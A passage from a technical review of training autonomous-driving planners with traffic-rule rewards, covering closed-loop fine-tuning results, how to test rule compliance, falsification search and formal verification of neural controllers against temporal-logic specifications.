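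A planner can also do well under one program and worse under another that encodes the same law differently. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the example of a planner that learned by driving among copies of itself. Its training program penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The researchers inspected 110 of the planner's red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that about 84% were of this kind.

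### Fine-tuned planners in closed loop

Other groups have tested fine-tuned planners in closed loop. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison and also uses GRPO. It starts with a network that predicts traffic from nuPlan recordings and fine-tunes the network's predictions for the ego vehicle. Over 10% of the training scenes contained speeding. The reward multiplies yes-or-no conditions, such as avoiding collisions, by a weighted sum of speed-limit compliance, comfort and progress. During training, a frozen copy of the original network controls the other vehicles, so they react to the planner.

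| Training | Speed limit | Collision avoidance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.6 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| GRPO with a fixed divisor | 99.5 | 97.3 | 91.9 |

These are benchmark scores out of 100. Standard GRPO nearly eliminated speeding but made collisions slightly more common. Tang and colleagues attribute the increase in collisions to dividing by the standard deviation. After the imitation stage, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and the division magnified their small differences in comfort until they counted as much as a collision. Replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number, which is equivalent to Dr. GRPO apart from the scale, solved the problem. Fine-tuning improved speed-limit compliance in closed loop, and the choice of divisor mattered much more here than it did for Dagda and colleagues' overall pass rates.

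*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a VLA while it drove in CARLA. One part of the model chooses a manoeuvre in words, and another turns it into a trajectory. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision, running a red light, ignoring a stop sign or leaving the route. On 220 short test routes, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 55.1%, about 13 more routes. The result for scenarios with traffic signs rose only from 56.9% to 57.9%, despite the penalties for red lights and stop signs. The larger gains were in giving way and overtaking.

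The improvement was also fragile. Two training passes gave the best result, and further passes reduced the success rate to 45.1%, lower than the imitation-only model's. Fu and colleagues attribute this drop to the network forgetting what it had learned earlier. When they removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, success fell to 46.7% even with two passes. Dagda and colleagues' best model had no such penalty, although its reward still compared every action with the expert's.

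In a much larger experiment, *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) froze a VLA and trained a small additional network to correct the VLA's path and speed. The training reward came from CaRL and multiplies progress by penalties. Training took about six days, with 64 simulators and 100 million steps. On long CARLA routes, the success rate rose from 0% to 25%.

On a benchmark of shorter routes, one version of their model scored 85.9 overall, compared with 85.1 for SimLingo, an imitation-trained VLA with the same underlying model. In traffic-sign scenarios, however, it scored 67.9% and SimLingo 82.5%, a gap that the overall scores do not show. If the fine-tuning started from a network comparable to SimLingo, it made the planner better at overtaking and giving way but worse at handling traffic signs, even though the reward penalised red-light and stop-sign violations.

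Instead of writing rules as code, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a vision-language model to judge from the image whether a trajectory runs a red light or crosses a solid line. Models of 2 to 8 billion parameters without this training judged correctly only 59% to 81% of the time, which is another reason to be cautious about rewards that depend on an unmodified image model. The trained model reached 97.6%, but the reference answers came from a larger vision-language model and not from people.

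Chen and colleagues then used these judgements to fine-tune a planner for closed-loop driving. A reward based on collisions, road boundaries, comfort and progress raised its driving score from 40.2 to 55.0. Adding both the model's legality score and its score for following navigation commands raised the driving score to 57.1, so the 2.1-point gain can't be credited to legality alone. The comfort score fell from 42.9 to 11.4.

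Fine-tuning can also make a planner slower. In the closed-loop tests of *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the rate of leaving the road from 24% to 12%, but progress fell from 54% to 48%. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) measures unnecessary caution directly, in a planner trained by imitation without rule rewards. With its training changes, the planner overshot the stop line at 6.8% of red lights instead of 7.3%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The same measurement would be useful for Dagda and colleagues' model, because all three of its rules favour slower driving and its reward does not include progress.

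## Testing whether the trained planner obeys the rules

Several fine-tuning experiments could not show whether the rule reward had worked, because the test reused the training program or lacked a comparison run. A developer can avoid most of these problems with little extra work by planning the test before training ends.

### Fixing the rules and choosing the test cases

The developer should write down the rules, their thresholds and the main comparison before seeing the results. A 25-metre gap can pass under one set of braking assumptions and fail under another, so anyone who sets the values afterwards can choose ones that favour the planner.

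Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why it matters to choose the comparison in advance. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, they asked language models to describe dangerous traffic scenes either as STL specifications or as loss code. In the comparison they had chosen beforehand, the specifications did better by 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −8 to +14, so the result is inconclusive. A broader count looks more convincing: the specifications produced 152 valid scenes out of 698, and the code produced 100. The paper gives both results, so readers can tell which one the researchers had committed to.

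The test cases must also differ enough from the training data. At 10 m/s and ten frames per second, a car moves only a metre between frames, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training images in the test set. Holding out whole drives and locations prevents this. Zeng and colleagues separated training from test scenes by recording period on two American motorways and by map elsewhere. In CARLA, a developer should also hold out whole scenario types, because the simulator has few scripted scenes and a planner can overfit to them, as *LaWanle* (2026) points out.

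Combinations of rules need the same treatment. A developer can list the rules that may be active together, much as Shah and colleagues listed the possible outcomes of a drive. For example, the developer could exclude from training every scene with both a pedestrian at a crossing and a car close ahead, then test whether the planner can handle the two rules together. Twelve rules give 4,096 combinations, so in practice the developer would test only those most likely to conflict.

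### Scoring with a separate monitor

A monitor is a program that decides whether a driven trajectory obeyed a rule. It should use exact robustness, since a smoothed score can mark a broken "eventually" rule as obeyed. Ideally, someone other than the training score's author writes the monitor from the plain wording of the rule, without reusing the training score's code. The developer can then inspect every case where the monitor and the training score disagree.

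Zeng and colleagues checked their generated scenes this way. Their specification's own monitor accepted 204 scenes, and independently written judges confirmed 203 of them. The judges also passed 81 scenes that the monitor had rejected. Agreement between the monitor and the judges is good evidence against programming errors, but both are based on the same idea of a valid scene. If two traffic-rule monitors are based on the same misreading of the law, both will give the same wrong verdict.

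The monitor also needs true scene data, from the simulator or from human-checked labels. CARLA supplies the exact road conditions and the positions of nearby pedestrians. Repeating Dagda and colleagues' test with these data would show how often their image model missed a pedestrian.

The planner can still receive imperfect perception, and comparing different planners on the same input helps show whether the planner or the perception is at fault. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept the perception of the end-to-end driving model UniAD and replaced only its planner. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 simulated runs. In 31 of these, the best conventional planner completed the route with the same perception, so faulty perception did not make those crashes inevitable.

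### Counting violations per encounter

Suppose a test makes 1,000 checks across several rules. Sixty of them are for the rule on giving way at pedestrian crossings, and the planner fails all 60. If it passes the other 940, its overall compliance rate is 94%. The imitation-only model of Dagda and colleagues had a similar overall rate even though it always broke one of the rules.

Counting only the frames in which the rule is active can still overstate compliance. If each encounter lasts 40 frames and the car is wrongly on the crossing for 10 of them, three quarters of the active frames pass even though the car breaks the rule in every encounter.

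| What the test counts | Passed | Total | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks of all rules | 940 | 1,000 | 94% |
| Frames with the crossing rule active | 1,800 | 2,400 | 75% |
| Encounters with the crossing rule | 0 | 60 | 0% |

An encounter begins when the rule's triggering condition becomes true and ends when the condition has been false for a fixed time, such as one second. Without this delay, one encounter would count as two if a car ahead briefly touched the lane marking. An encounter counts as a failure if the planner violates the rule at any point during it.

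The number of times a rule applies depends on how the planner drives. If a cautious planner reaches only 40 of the 60 crossings before the simulation ends and breaks the rule at 4 of them, its compliance rate is 90% for the crossings it reached. The developer should report 36 passes, 4 failures and 20 crossings not reached, because the planner wasn't tested at those 20.

### Depth, duration and the worst cases

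The test should report results separately for each rule, including how far and for how long the planner broke it. Two planners may each violate the safe distance in 10 of 100 encounters, but one might fall 0.2 metres short for half a second while the other follows 12 metres too closely for twenty seconds. The depth of a violation is the lowest margin of the required condition while the rule is active. It should not be calculated from the full "if… then" formula, because the trigger can cap the score, as it did when following at 5 metres scored better than following at 15.

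For each rule, the developer should also replay the encounters with the lowest margins. Some will result from errors in the monitor, such as a misplaced stop line, while others may reveal a dangerous pattern in the planner's driving that barely affects the average margin.

Existing benchmark scores can hide violations. NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores four-second plans on recorded scenes. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), NAVSIM's extended score ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one, so a planner that copies a human's rolling stop would lose no points for it. Some closed-loop scores also reward resemblance to the recorded driver, which *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes as an imitation bias.

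### When open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

A planner can produce a lawful plan at every step of an open-loop test and still break the rule when it drives. Suppose it approaches a red light and always plans to hold its speed for half a second, then brake to a stop before the line. In the open-loop test, the human in the recording is already braking, so each plan starts at a speed from which the car can still stop in time. In a closed-loop test, the planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second and executes only the first tenth of a second of each, so it keeps postponing the braking until no plan can stop the car before the line.

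*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* shows how large the disagreement can be. The table gives some of its scores, out of 100, from 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The open-loop score measures only closeness to the human trajectory.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
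| IDM (hand-written car-following) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human trajectory | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open receives only the centreline of its route and its own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner. In one closed-loop scenario, it extrapolated its small errors until it left the road. IDM took a different lane from the human in the same scenario, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulated traffic. In the last row, the human's own trajectory scored 14 points lower when the other cars stopped following the recording.

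Rule scores seem to predict closed-loop results better than distance from a human trajectory does. Wang and colleagues compared published results on NAVSIM, whose score combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For distance error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the values they list give about −0.14, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. *NAVSIM* (2024) also found that its score matched closed-loop results better than distance error did.

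Even with only eight planners, the ranking changed between open-loop and closed-loop testing. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, since Bench2Drive penalises slow cars. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress in open loop than either of the two planners that moved ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking.

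An open-loop rule test is therefore a reasonable way to screen many versions of a planner, but the final comparison needs closed-loop driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly recommends using at least one test of each kind. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway work zones, notes that open-loop replay also can't measure a loss of progress, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

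### Control runs

A higher compliance rate after training with rules doesn't show that the rules caused it. To test whether they did, a developer needs to compare several versions of the planner that start from the same network and use the same data and number of training steps.

| Version | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Extra training with the rule term set to zero | How much comes from further training alone |
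| Extra training with all rules | The total gain |
| Extra training with one rule removed, repeated for each rule | Whether each rule improves the behaviour it describes |

With three rules, this makes five versions. Training each with three random seeds takes fifteen runs. The first version, which Dagda and colleagues left out, is the most important.

Zeng and colleagues ran a comparable control when they fine-tuned a published planner on dangerous scenes. They trained every version on the planner's original data again and added new scenes for all but one. The "ordinary" scenes are the dangerous scenes before the researchers edited in an attacking vehicle. Progress is the distance the planner drove as a share of the distance the recorded driver covered, measured in harmless versions of the test scenes.

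| Scenes added | Failures in dangerous scenes | Failures in harmless versions | Change in progress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Ordinary | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 |
| Dangerous | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 |
| Dangerous, demonstrator keeps a 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 |

A failure is a collision that is the planner's fault or a departure from the drivable area. Adding ordinary scenes made the planner worse in dangerous situations, so more data alone can't explain the improvement from adding dangerous scenes. Without this control, the gain from the dangerous scenes would look like 2.8 points instead of 6.5. In the last row, only one STL clause in the demonstrations changed, and this reduced failures by more than adding the dangerous scenes had.

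Control runs can also show that a gain is too small to trust. *MOVER* (2026) passes information about events in the scene to an existing planner. Over three seeds, the new version averaged a driving score of 96.52, compared with 95.58 for a matched fine-tuning of the same planner and 95.92 for a second control that distributed the information uniformly. The new version beat the second control with every seed, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.47 to 1.67. The published version of the original planner had scored 96.34, so part of the apparent gain may come from weak controls.

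Planners need to be trained more than once because the result of a single run can be very misleading. With its original settings, Roach had an average driving score of 22 and a standard deviation of 14 between runs. Jaeger and colleagues trained most of their planners with five seeds, and tested each one three times because the simulator's results also vary.

Comparing the trained planner with a conventional rule-based one shows whether learning was worthwhile. *LaWanle* cites a test on 28 kinds of dangerous events, where the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Look built sixteen conventional planners from textbook methods, and nine of them scored higher than UniAD's learned planner using the same perception. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8.

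The comparison is fair only if the rule-based planner doesn't use the test's score to choose its trajectories. PDM-Closed nearly does this, because its scoring function closely resembles the nuPlan metric. Look's planners use their own cost functions, and one of them still came within 3 points of PDM-Closed on the standard nuPlan test with replayed traffic.

### Measuring the side effects

A planner can break fewer rules simply by driving slowly, and some scores don't show this. All sixteen of Look's planners had fewer collisions per driven step than UniAD's planner. The best two also completed more of the route, but the others drove more slowly and completed less. *Towards learning-based planning* observes that the nuPlan metrics reward conservative driving. Scores on a single benchmark can also change considerably depending on how it treats slow driving. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9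 on Bench2Drive when the score includes penalties for driving too slowly, and 73.9 when the benchmark reports those penalties separately and allows more time.

Progress should therefore be measured separately, preferably in harmless versions of the test scenes, as in the table above. In those scenes, the planner trained with the 1.5-second gap lost 3.7 points of progress, but it braked harder than 3 m/s² in only 0.5% of drives, compared with 0.8% for the planner trained without new scenes. Counting only hard braking would have missed the slowdown.

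Needless braking includes gentle slowing when no rule requires it and nothing is in the way. It also includes stopping at green lights, since a planner can avoid running red lights by stopping at green and waiting for the light to turn red.

The developer should also count all collisions, including those that are the other driver's fault. Many benchmarks leave these out, but a planner that brakes more often may get rear-ended more often. Finally, the test should include rules not used in training. A planner trained only on following distance might keep its distance by changing lanes across a solid line, and only a monitor for solid lines would detect this.

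### Searching for failures

Ordinary driving contains few difficult encounters, so a planner can pass a long test without meeting the situation in which it fails. Developers can write such a situation as an STL specification and generate scenes that satisfy it. In one of the specifications used by Zeng and colleagues, the car ahead must brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, and the ego vehicle must hit it if it doesn't react. A program builds the scene in three steps:

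- It takes an ordinary scene and changes the lead car's motion as little as possible until the lead car satisfies its part of the specification. The ego vehicle keeps its original motion during this step.
- It finds the moment at which the ego vehicle could notice the braking and adds a reaction time of 0.6 seconds.
- It keeps the lead car's motion fixed and searches for a response by the ego vehicle that avoids the collision. If there is none, it rejects the scene.

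The program must not let the ego vehicle's rules change the lead car's motion. When Zeng and colleagues allowed this, the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe was to cancel the attack, and the share of valid scenes fell from 71% to 1%.

Learned planners then replaced the generated ego vehicle. In scenes generated from the nuScenes dataset, one planner failed 6% of the time and another 17%, compared with 0% and 2% in the original scenes. These rates depend on how dangerous the developer makes the scenes. When the specification required more urgent braking from the ego vehicle, the second planner's failure rate in lead-car scenes rose from 13% to 42%. The rates are useful for comparing planners on the same scenes, but they don't estimate how often a planner would fail on the road.

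Generation also works better for some rules than for others. For scenes where a vehicle turns across the ego vehicle's path, only 13% of attempts on nuScenes were valid, and at most 2% on a second dataset. A generated test set may therefore contain few of the junction scenes where priority rules matter.

Falsification searches for a failure of one particular planner. Given a rule $\varphi$ and a set $X$ of possible scenes, it looks for

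$$\min_{x \in X}\ \rho(\varphi, \tau(x)),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the trajectory that the planner drives in scene $x$. The scene might have three adjustable values: the initial gap, the moment at which the car ahead brakes and how hard it brakes. A program simulates the drive, computes the robustness of the safe-distance rule and uses the result to choose the next scene. If successive scenes score +6, +2.5 and +0.4 metres, the search is approaching a violation, and a score of −0.8 means that it has found one.

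The search needs only the score, so it works with any planner and simulator. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws many random scenes, keeps the lowest-scoring tenth and draws the next batch near them. Shah and colleagues name S-TaLiRo and VerifAI as established falsification tools.

The set $X$ has to exclude impossible tests. If a car may appear 2 metres ahead at motorway speed, every planner will fail and the developer will learn nothing. Zeng and colleagues checked their valid scenes with a simple driver that reacts after the delay and then brakes in its lane. This driver avoided every collision without braking harder than 2 m/s².

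Capped scores can misdirect the search as well, so once a rule is active, the search should use the margin of the required condition. The search may also keep returning variants of the same failure, so the developer should run it separately for each rule and for the most important combinations of rules.

Failures found by the search program should not count toward the compliance rate, because the program selected those scenes for being difficult. A developer can add these scenes to the training data, but must then run a new search on the retrained planner.

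## Why a better compliance rate is not a guarantee

A planner can do well in every test described so far and still break a rule in an untested scene. The tests measure how often the planner complies, whereas a guarantee covers every case within stated assumptions.

### An average and a claim about every case

Let $s$ be a scene, including the starting state of every vehicle, and let $\tau_\theta(s)$ be the trajectory that a planner with weights $\theta$ drives from there. Training on robustness tries to raise an average,

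$$E_{s\sim D}\big[\rho(\varphi,\tau_\theta(s))\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that supplies the training scenes. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*, maximise this expected robustness directly. Meng and Fan minimise a rule loss averaged over a finite sample of starting states.

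A guarantee is a claim about each scene in a defined set $S$. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, state it in essentially this form:

$$\rho(\varphi,\tau_\theta(s)) > 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in S .$$

The value has to exceed zero because a robustness of exactly zero leaves open whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

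A high average score does not guarantee that every run follows the rules, because high scores in some runs can offset violations in others, as they did when robustness was the reward. If a planner scores +2 in 99% of its runs and −8 in the 1% that violate a rule, its average is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 8 = 1.9. If further training raised the good runs to +3 and left the bad ones unchanged, the average would rise to 2.89 with as many violations as before.

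A developer can learn more from a rule loss with a margin than from average robustness. Suppose the loss $\max(0, \gamma-\rho)$ averages $L$ over all of $D$. Each violation has a loss of at least $\gamma$, so violations make up at most $L/\gamma$ of the scenes. With a margin of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.005, that limit is 1%. The limit reaches zero only if the loss is zero throughout $D$, but a training program measures the loss on a sample. Even if the loss were zero throughout $D$, the planner could still break the rule in scenes that $D$ never produces.

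### Why violations remain after training

A trained planner may break a rule for several separate reasons, and more data or more training helps with only some of them.

| Reason for the violation | Would more data help? | Would more training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule earns more than it costs | No | No, it can make the violation more reliable |
| The optimiser has not found the best policy | Sometimes | Often, but some runs get worse |
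| The scene differs from those in training | Yes, but some scenes will always be missing | No, if the scenes stay the same |
| Other drivers react to the new planner | Only data that include these reactions | Only with realistic reactions |
| The formula does not match the law | No | No |
| No lawful action is left | No | Only if the planner caused the situation |

**The size of the penalty.** If running a light gains progress worth 5 points and incurs a penalty of 3, the best policy runs the light. A penalty of 6 would prevent this violation but not one that gains 7 points. When the outcome is uncertain, even a large penalty leaves some risk worth taking. A planner that breaks the rule with probability $p$ and incurs a penalty $P$ each time loses $pP$ on average, so it should accept the risk whenever $pP$ is smaller than the gain. For a gain of 5 and a penalty of 100, it accepts any risk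 below 5%. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would require a penalty of 500,000, which brings back the problem of planners learning not to drive early in training.

The optimiser may fail to find a policy that follows the rules. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned cruise-control networks for another 200,000 steps with a reward based on STL. None of the resulting controllers avoided collisions in all test drives, and in some runs the reward fell substantially. Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that no reinforcement-learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a finite number of interactions, except for the simplest formulas in linear temporal logic. A rule that must hold forever is not simple in this sense, but a traffic rule with a fixed time limit probably is, since a drive of known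 length settles whether the car kept it.

Kresse and colleagues also trained a controller for a simulated car that had no unsafe run in 1,000 random test drives, but a verification program could not rule out a violation after three control steps. The researchers made the controller provably safe by changing its action in 39 small regions of the state space, several of which the test drives had almost never entered. They leave open whether the controller would have failed there or the program's estimate was too cautious.

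The scenes a planner encounters depend partly on how other drivers react to it. A planner that leaves longer gaps than the people in its training data may invite more cut-ins, and would then have to restore the safe distance more often than they did. Recordings made without the planner on the road don't include these reactions. A developer can collect new data with the planner driving, but retraining on that data changes the planner, and other drivers may react differently again.

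Perfect compliance with a formula that omits a legal exception is not the same as compliance with the law, whether the compliance is measured or proved.

A planner can end up in a state where no action is lawful. Suppose a car closes in on a slower one at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². If the slower car keeps its speed, the car behind needs 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to avoid a collision. At 6 metres it will crash whatever the planner does. Kresse and colleagues call the set of all such states the losing set. At 7 metres the planner can still brake in time, but a delay of 0.1 seconds closes the gap by a metre and puts the car in the losing set. Training can teach a planner to brake before this point, but it can't help if another driver cuts in 4 metres ahead at the same closing speed. A guarantee must therefore either leave such scenes out of $S$ or assume that other drivers don't cut in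 like this.

### How far better training can go

Good training methods can partly deal with several of these problems. The right penalty can remove the benefit of breaking a rule, constrained training can set the permitted number of violations to zero, and enough data can make unseen situations very rare.

In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if it is finite and the best solution still contains no violation. The penalty in the tailgating example from imitation learning was exact. The human drove 4 metres too close, and with a weight of 8 the best gap margin was exactly zero. That weight was enough because, at the safe distance, moving towards the human's position reduces the imitation loss at a rate of 8 per metre. A finite penalty can therefore remove every violation from the best solution. But if another human had driven 6 metres too close, the weight would have to be 12, and nobody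 knows the largest weight that an unseen scene might require. Exactness also describes only the best solution, which the optimiser may not find, and it assumes that a lawful solution exists.

In constrained training, a limit of zero violations per drive is logically stronger than a limit of 0.1. The number of violations can't be negative, so if its expected value is zero, violations have probability zero under the training distribution. But the training program only has an estimate of the expected value, and a planner that breaks a rule in one drive out of 10,000 will often complete a round without violations. A limit of zero also means that the penalty weight on violations can never fall, because the measured number is never below the limit. Every accidental violation therefore raises the weight permanently, and the planner may end up standing still.

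Large training sets can make violations rare, which may matter more to other road users than a proof of compliance would. But a large fleet can still commit many violations. If a rule applies to each of a million cars 50 times a day, and the cars break it once in every 10,000 times, they commit 5,000 violations a day.

Developers can also deliberately search for failures and retrain on them. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) describes this as a common way to improve networks trained on STL, but adds that it is still difficult to formally verify that such a network satisfies its formula for all inputs. Failures may remain even when the search stops finding them.

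Samples can support a proof if we know how quickly robustness can change between them. Hashemi and colleagues do this by dividing the set of starting states into boxes and computing the robustness at each box's corners. If the lowest corner value is 0.6 and robustness changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, the whole box is safe as long as its diagonal is shorter than 0.2. In one small test, they split a square into 4 boxes, then 16, and then divided the 8 that were still unproven, which completed the proof in 90 seconds.

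The number of boxes grows very fast with the number of inputs. With the same values and inputs that range from 0 to 1, a uniform grid needs this many boxes:

| Inputs | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 6 | 4.8 million |
| 20 | About $10^{27}$ |

No training set covers a traffic scene this densely if the scene has twenty relevant numbers.

### What a proof needs

A proof about a learned planner starts with a bounded set of inputs, such as all gaps from 20 to 60 metres and all speeds from 10 to 30 m/s. It also needs a model of how the vehicle moves and what the surrounding traffic may do. A program computes the range of outputs the network can produce for this set, uses the model to find the possible next states, and repeats both steps until the rule's time limit. If none of these states breaks the rule, the planner can't break it from any starting state in the set, provided the model is right.

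A controller with a single neuron shows how this works and why it can fail. A car is 5 metres behind another and closing at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s. The controller brakes so that the closing speed halves every second. The verification program computes a range for every quantity, most simply by treating the ranges as independent.

| Time | Gaps that can really occur (m) | Computed range (m) | Computed range, four starting sets (m) |
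|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 s | 1.25 to 2.75 | 0.75 to 3.25 | 1.13 to 2.88 |
| 3 s | 0.63 to 2.38 | −0.88 to 3.88 | 0.25 to 2.75 |

The third column contains a collision that can't happen. The program combines the highest closing speed with the weakest braking, although the controller always brakes hardest when the closing speed is highest. This error grows with every step. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe.

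The last column divides the starting speeds into four equal parts and repeats the calculation for each. The gap now stays positive in every part, which proves that the car doesn't collide within three seconds. Another remedy is to store the outputs as straight-line functions of the inputs, so the program keeps track of which braking goes with which speed. This would give the exact ranges in this example.

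Modern verification programs use both remedies. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that encloses a network between linear bounds, splits the input set where those bounds are inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a GPU. The program checks conditions of the form $F(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in a box. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) notes that various logical formulas can be rewritten in this form.

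Hashemi and colleagues do so for STL by turning the formula itself into a network. Robustness consists of minima and maxima, and ordinary neurons can compute these exactly. With $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, the commonest activation function, the minimum is

$$\min(x,y)=\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(x+y)-\text{ReLU}(-x-y)-\text{ReLU}(x-y)-\text{ReLU}(y-x)\big].$$

One way to verify a controller is to connect it, a model of the vehicle and the formula into one large network, with a copy of the controller and the model for each time step. The network's input is the starting state and its output is the robustness of the whole drive. If the lowest possible output over a set of starting states is positive, the controller satisfies the formula from every state in that set. The calculation uses no smoothing, so a positive result can't come from a smoothing error.

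### Controllers verified against temporal logic

Most earlier proofs of this kind covered only requirements to reach one region and avoid another. Manganaris and colleagues credit Hashemi and colleagues with extending them to general STL formulas. The controllers were small, as shown in the table, where the parameter counts include weights and biases.

| Task | Layer sizes | Parameters | Steps | Time for the proof |
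|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a distance from the car ahead | 5, 20, 20, 20, 1 | 980 | 53 | 260 s |
| Reach a region and avoid two others | 3, 100, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 520 | 50 | 1,903 s |
| Fly a quadrotor around an obstacle | 6, 10, 3, 3 | 120 | 20 | About 40 minutes for most of 64 parts |
| Settle into ever smaller regions | 2, 30, 30, 30, 2 | 2,000 | 60 | 4.3 hours for 25 parts |

A faster, approximate calculation proved the first result in 24 seconds but failed on the second. In the first task, the margins were large enough that cruder bounds sufficed. In the second, the exact lower and upper bounds on robustness both rounded to 0.0058, but the approximate bounds were −0.03 and +0.01, which could not rule out a violation. Training with a larger required margin may therefore make a planner easier to verify as well as more likely to comply.

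The distance-keeping result is closest to a traffic rule, but a proof, like a test, can succeed because the rule is never triggered. Under this rule, if the gap falls below 10 metres plus the distance driven in 1.4 seconds, the car must restore slightly more than this gap within 0.3 seconds. At the starting speed of about 30 m/s, the trigger is a gap of roughly 52 metres, and the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart. The proof gives a robustness of at least 15.9 for the whole drive of about five seconds. A value this high is hardly possible unless the gap stays above the trigger throughout, so the controller almost certainly never had to restore it.

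The proof also assumes that the car ahead brakes in one prescribed way. The vehicle model was itself a network that the researchers had fitted to 1.5 million samples of the equations of motion, so strictly speaking, the result is about this network.

Other programs bound the states of much larger systems, though without checking an STL formula. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) computed bounds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range they found by simulating 100,000 samples. Long horizons were harder to bound. When they extended the horizon for a single quadrotor under a learned controller to up to five times its original length, 42% of the calculations ended with infinite bounds. Splitting the starting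 set reduced this to 24%.

### Including the verifier in training

Developers usually train a network first and then try to verify it. If the proof fails, they retrain and hope for a better result. Several methods instead use information from the verifier during training.

Shen and Chou add the width of the computed ranges to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \log(1+V),$$

where $V$ is the sum of the widths over all state variables and time steps. In the example with one neuron, the ranges for the gap are 1, 2.5 and 4.75 metres wide, so the gap adds 8.25 to $V$. Gradients of this sum change the network so that small differences at the start no longer lead to large differences in the bounds. Training begins with short horizons, because the bounds of an untrained network can become so wide that the gradients are useless. The trained networks had much tighter bounds and performed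 only slightly worse at prediction or tracking.

This loss makes a network easier to verify but doesn't make it obey a rule. For example, a controller that always hits the car ahead at the same spot would have very narrow ranges. The developer still has to add a rule loss and run the verifier on the finished network. Shen and Chou also note that their guarantees apply to the learned model of the dynamics, which may differ from the real system.

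Li and colleagues describe counterexample-guided training, in which a verifier searches for an input that breaks the requirement and the program retrains the network on it. The loop resembles retraining on failures from a falsification search, but a verifier can also prove that no such input exists, which ends it.

Retraining on counterexamples may create new failures elsewhere, because every weight affects many situations. Kresse and colleagues therefore change individual actions. Their method, ReachECO, needs a controller that divides the state space into cells and takes a single action in each. It works roughly as follows:

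- The verifier computes all states that the car might reach, one step at a time, until some of them could lead to a violation at the next step.
- The program tries other actions in those cells. If none avoids the violation, it goes back one step and tries again from there. In the earlier example, it would go back from 6 metres, where braking comes too late, to 7 metres.
- It combines the changes into one controller, which may mean resolving conflicts between them, and resumes verification from the earliest step that they affect.

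If the program finds no solution even at the starting states, it reports that it doesn't know whether a safe controller exists.

ReachECO repaired and verified five cruise controllers that had to avoid hitting a car driving at constant speed. It took about 19 seconds per controller when given only that a collision is unsafe, and 2 seconds when also given the losing set. The proofs cover all future time because the set of computed states eventually stopped growing, so it contains every later state. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repairs did not harm performance on the original task here. Retraining on counterexamples also produced verified controllers when the losing set was known, but it changed the action in 97% of the cells, compared with 8% for ReachECO.

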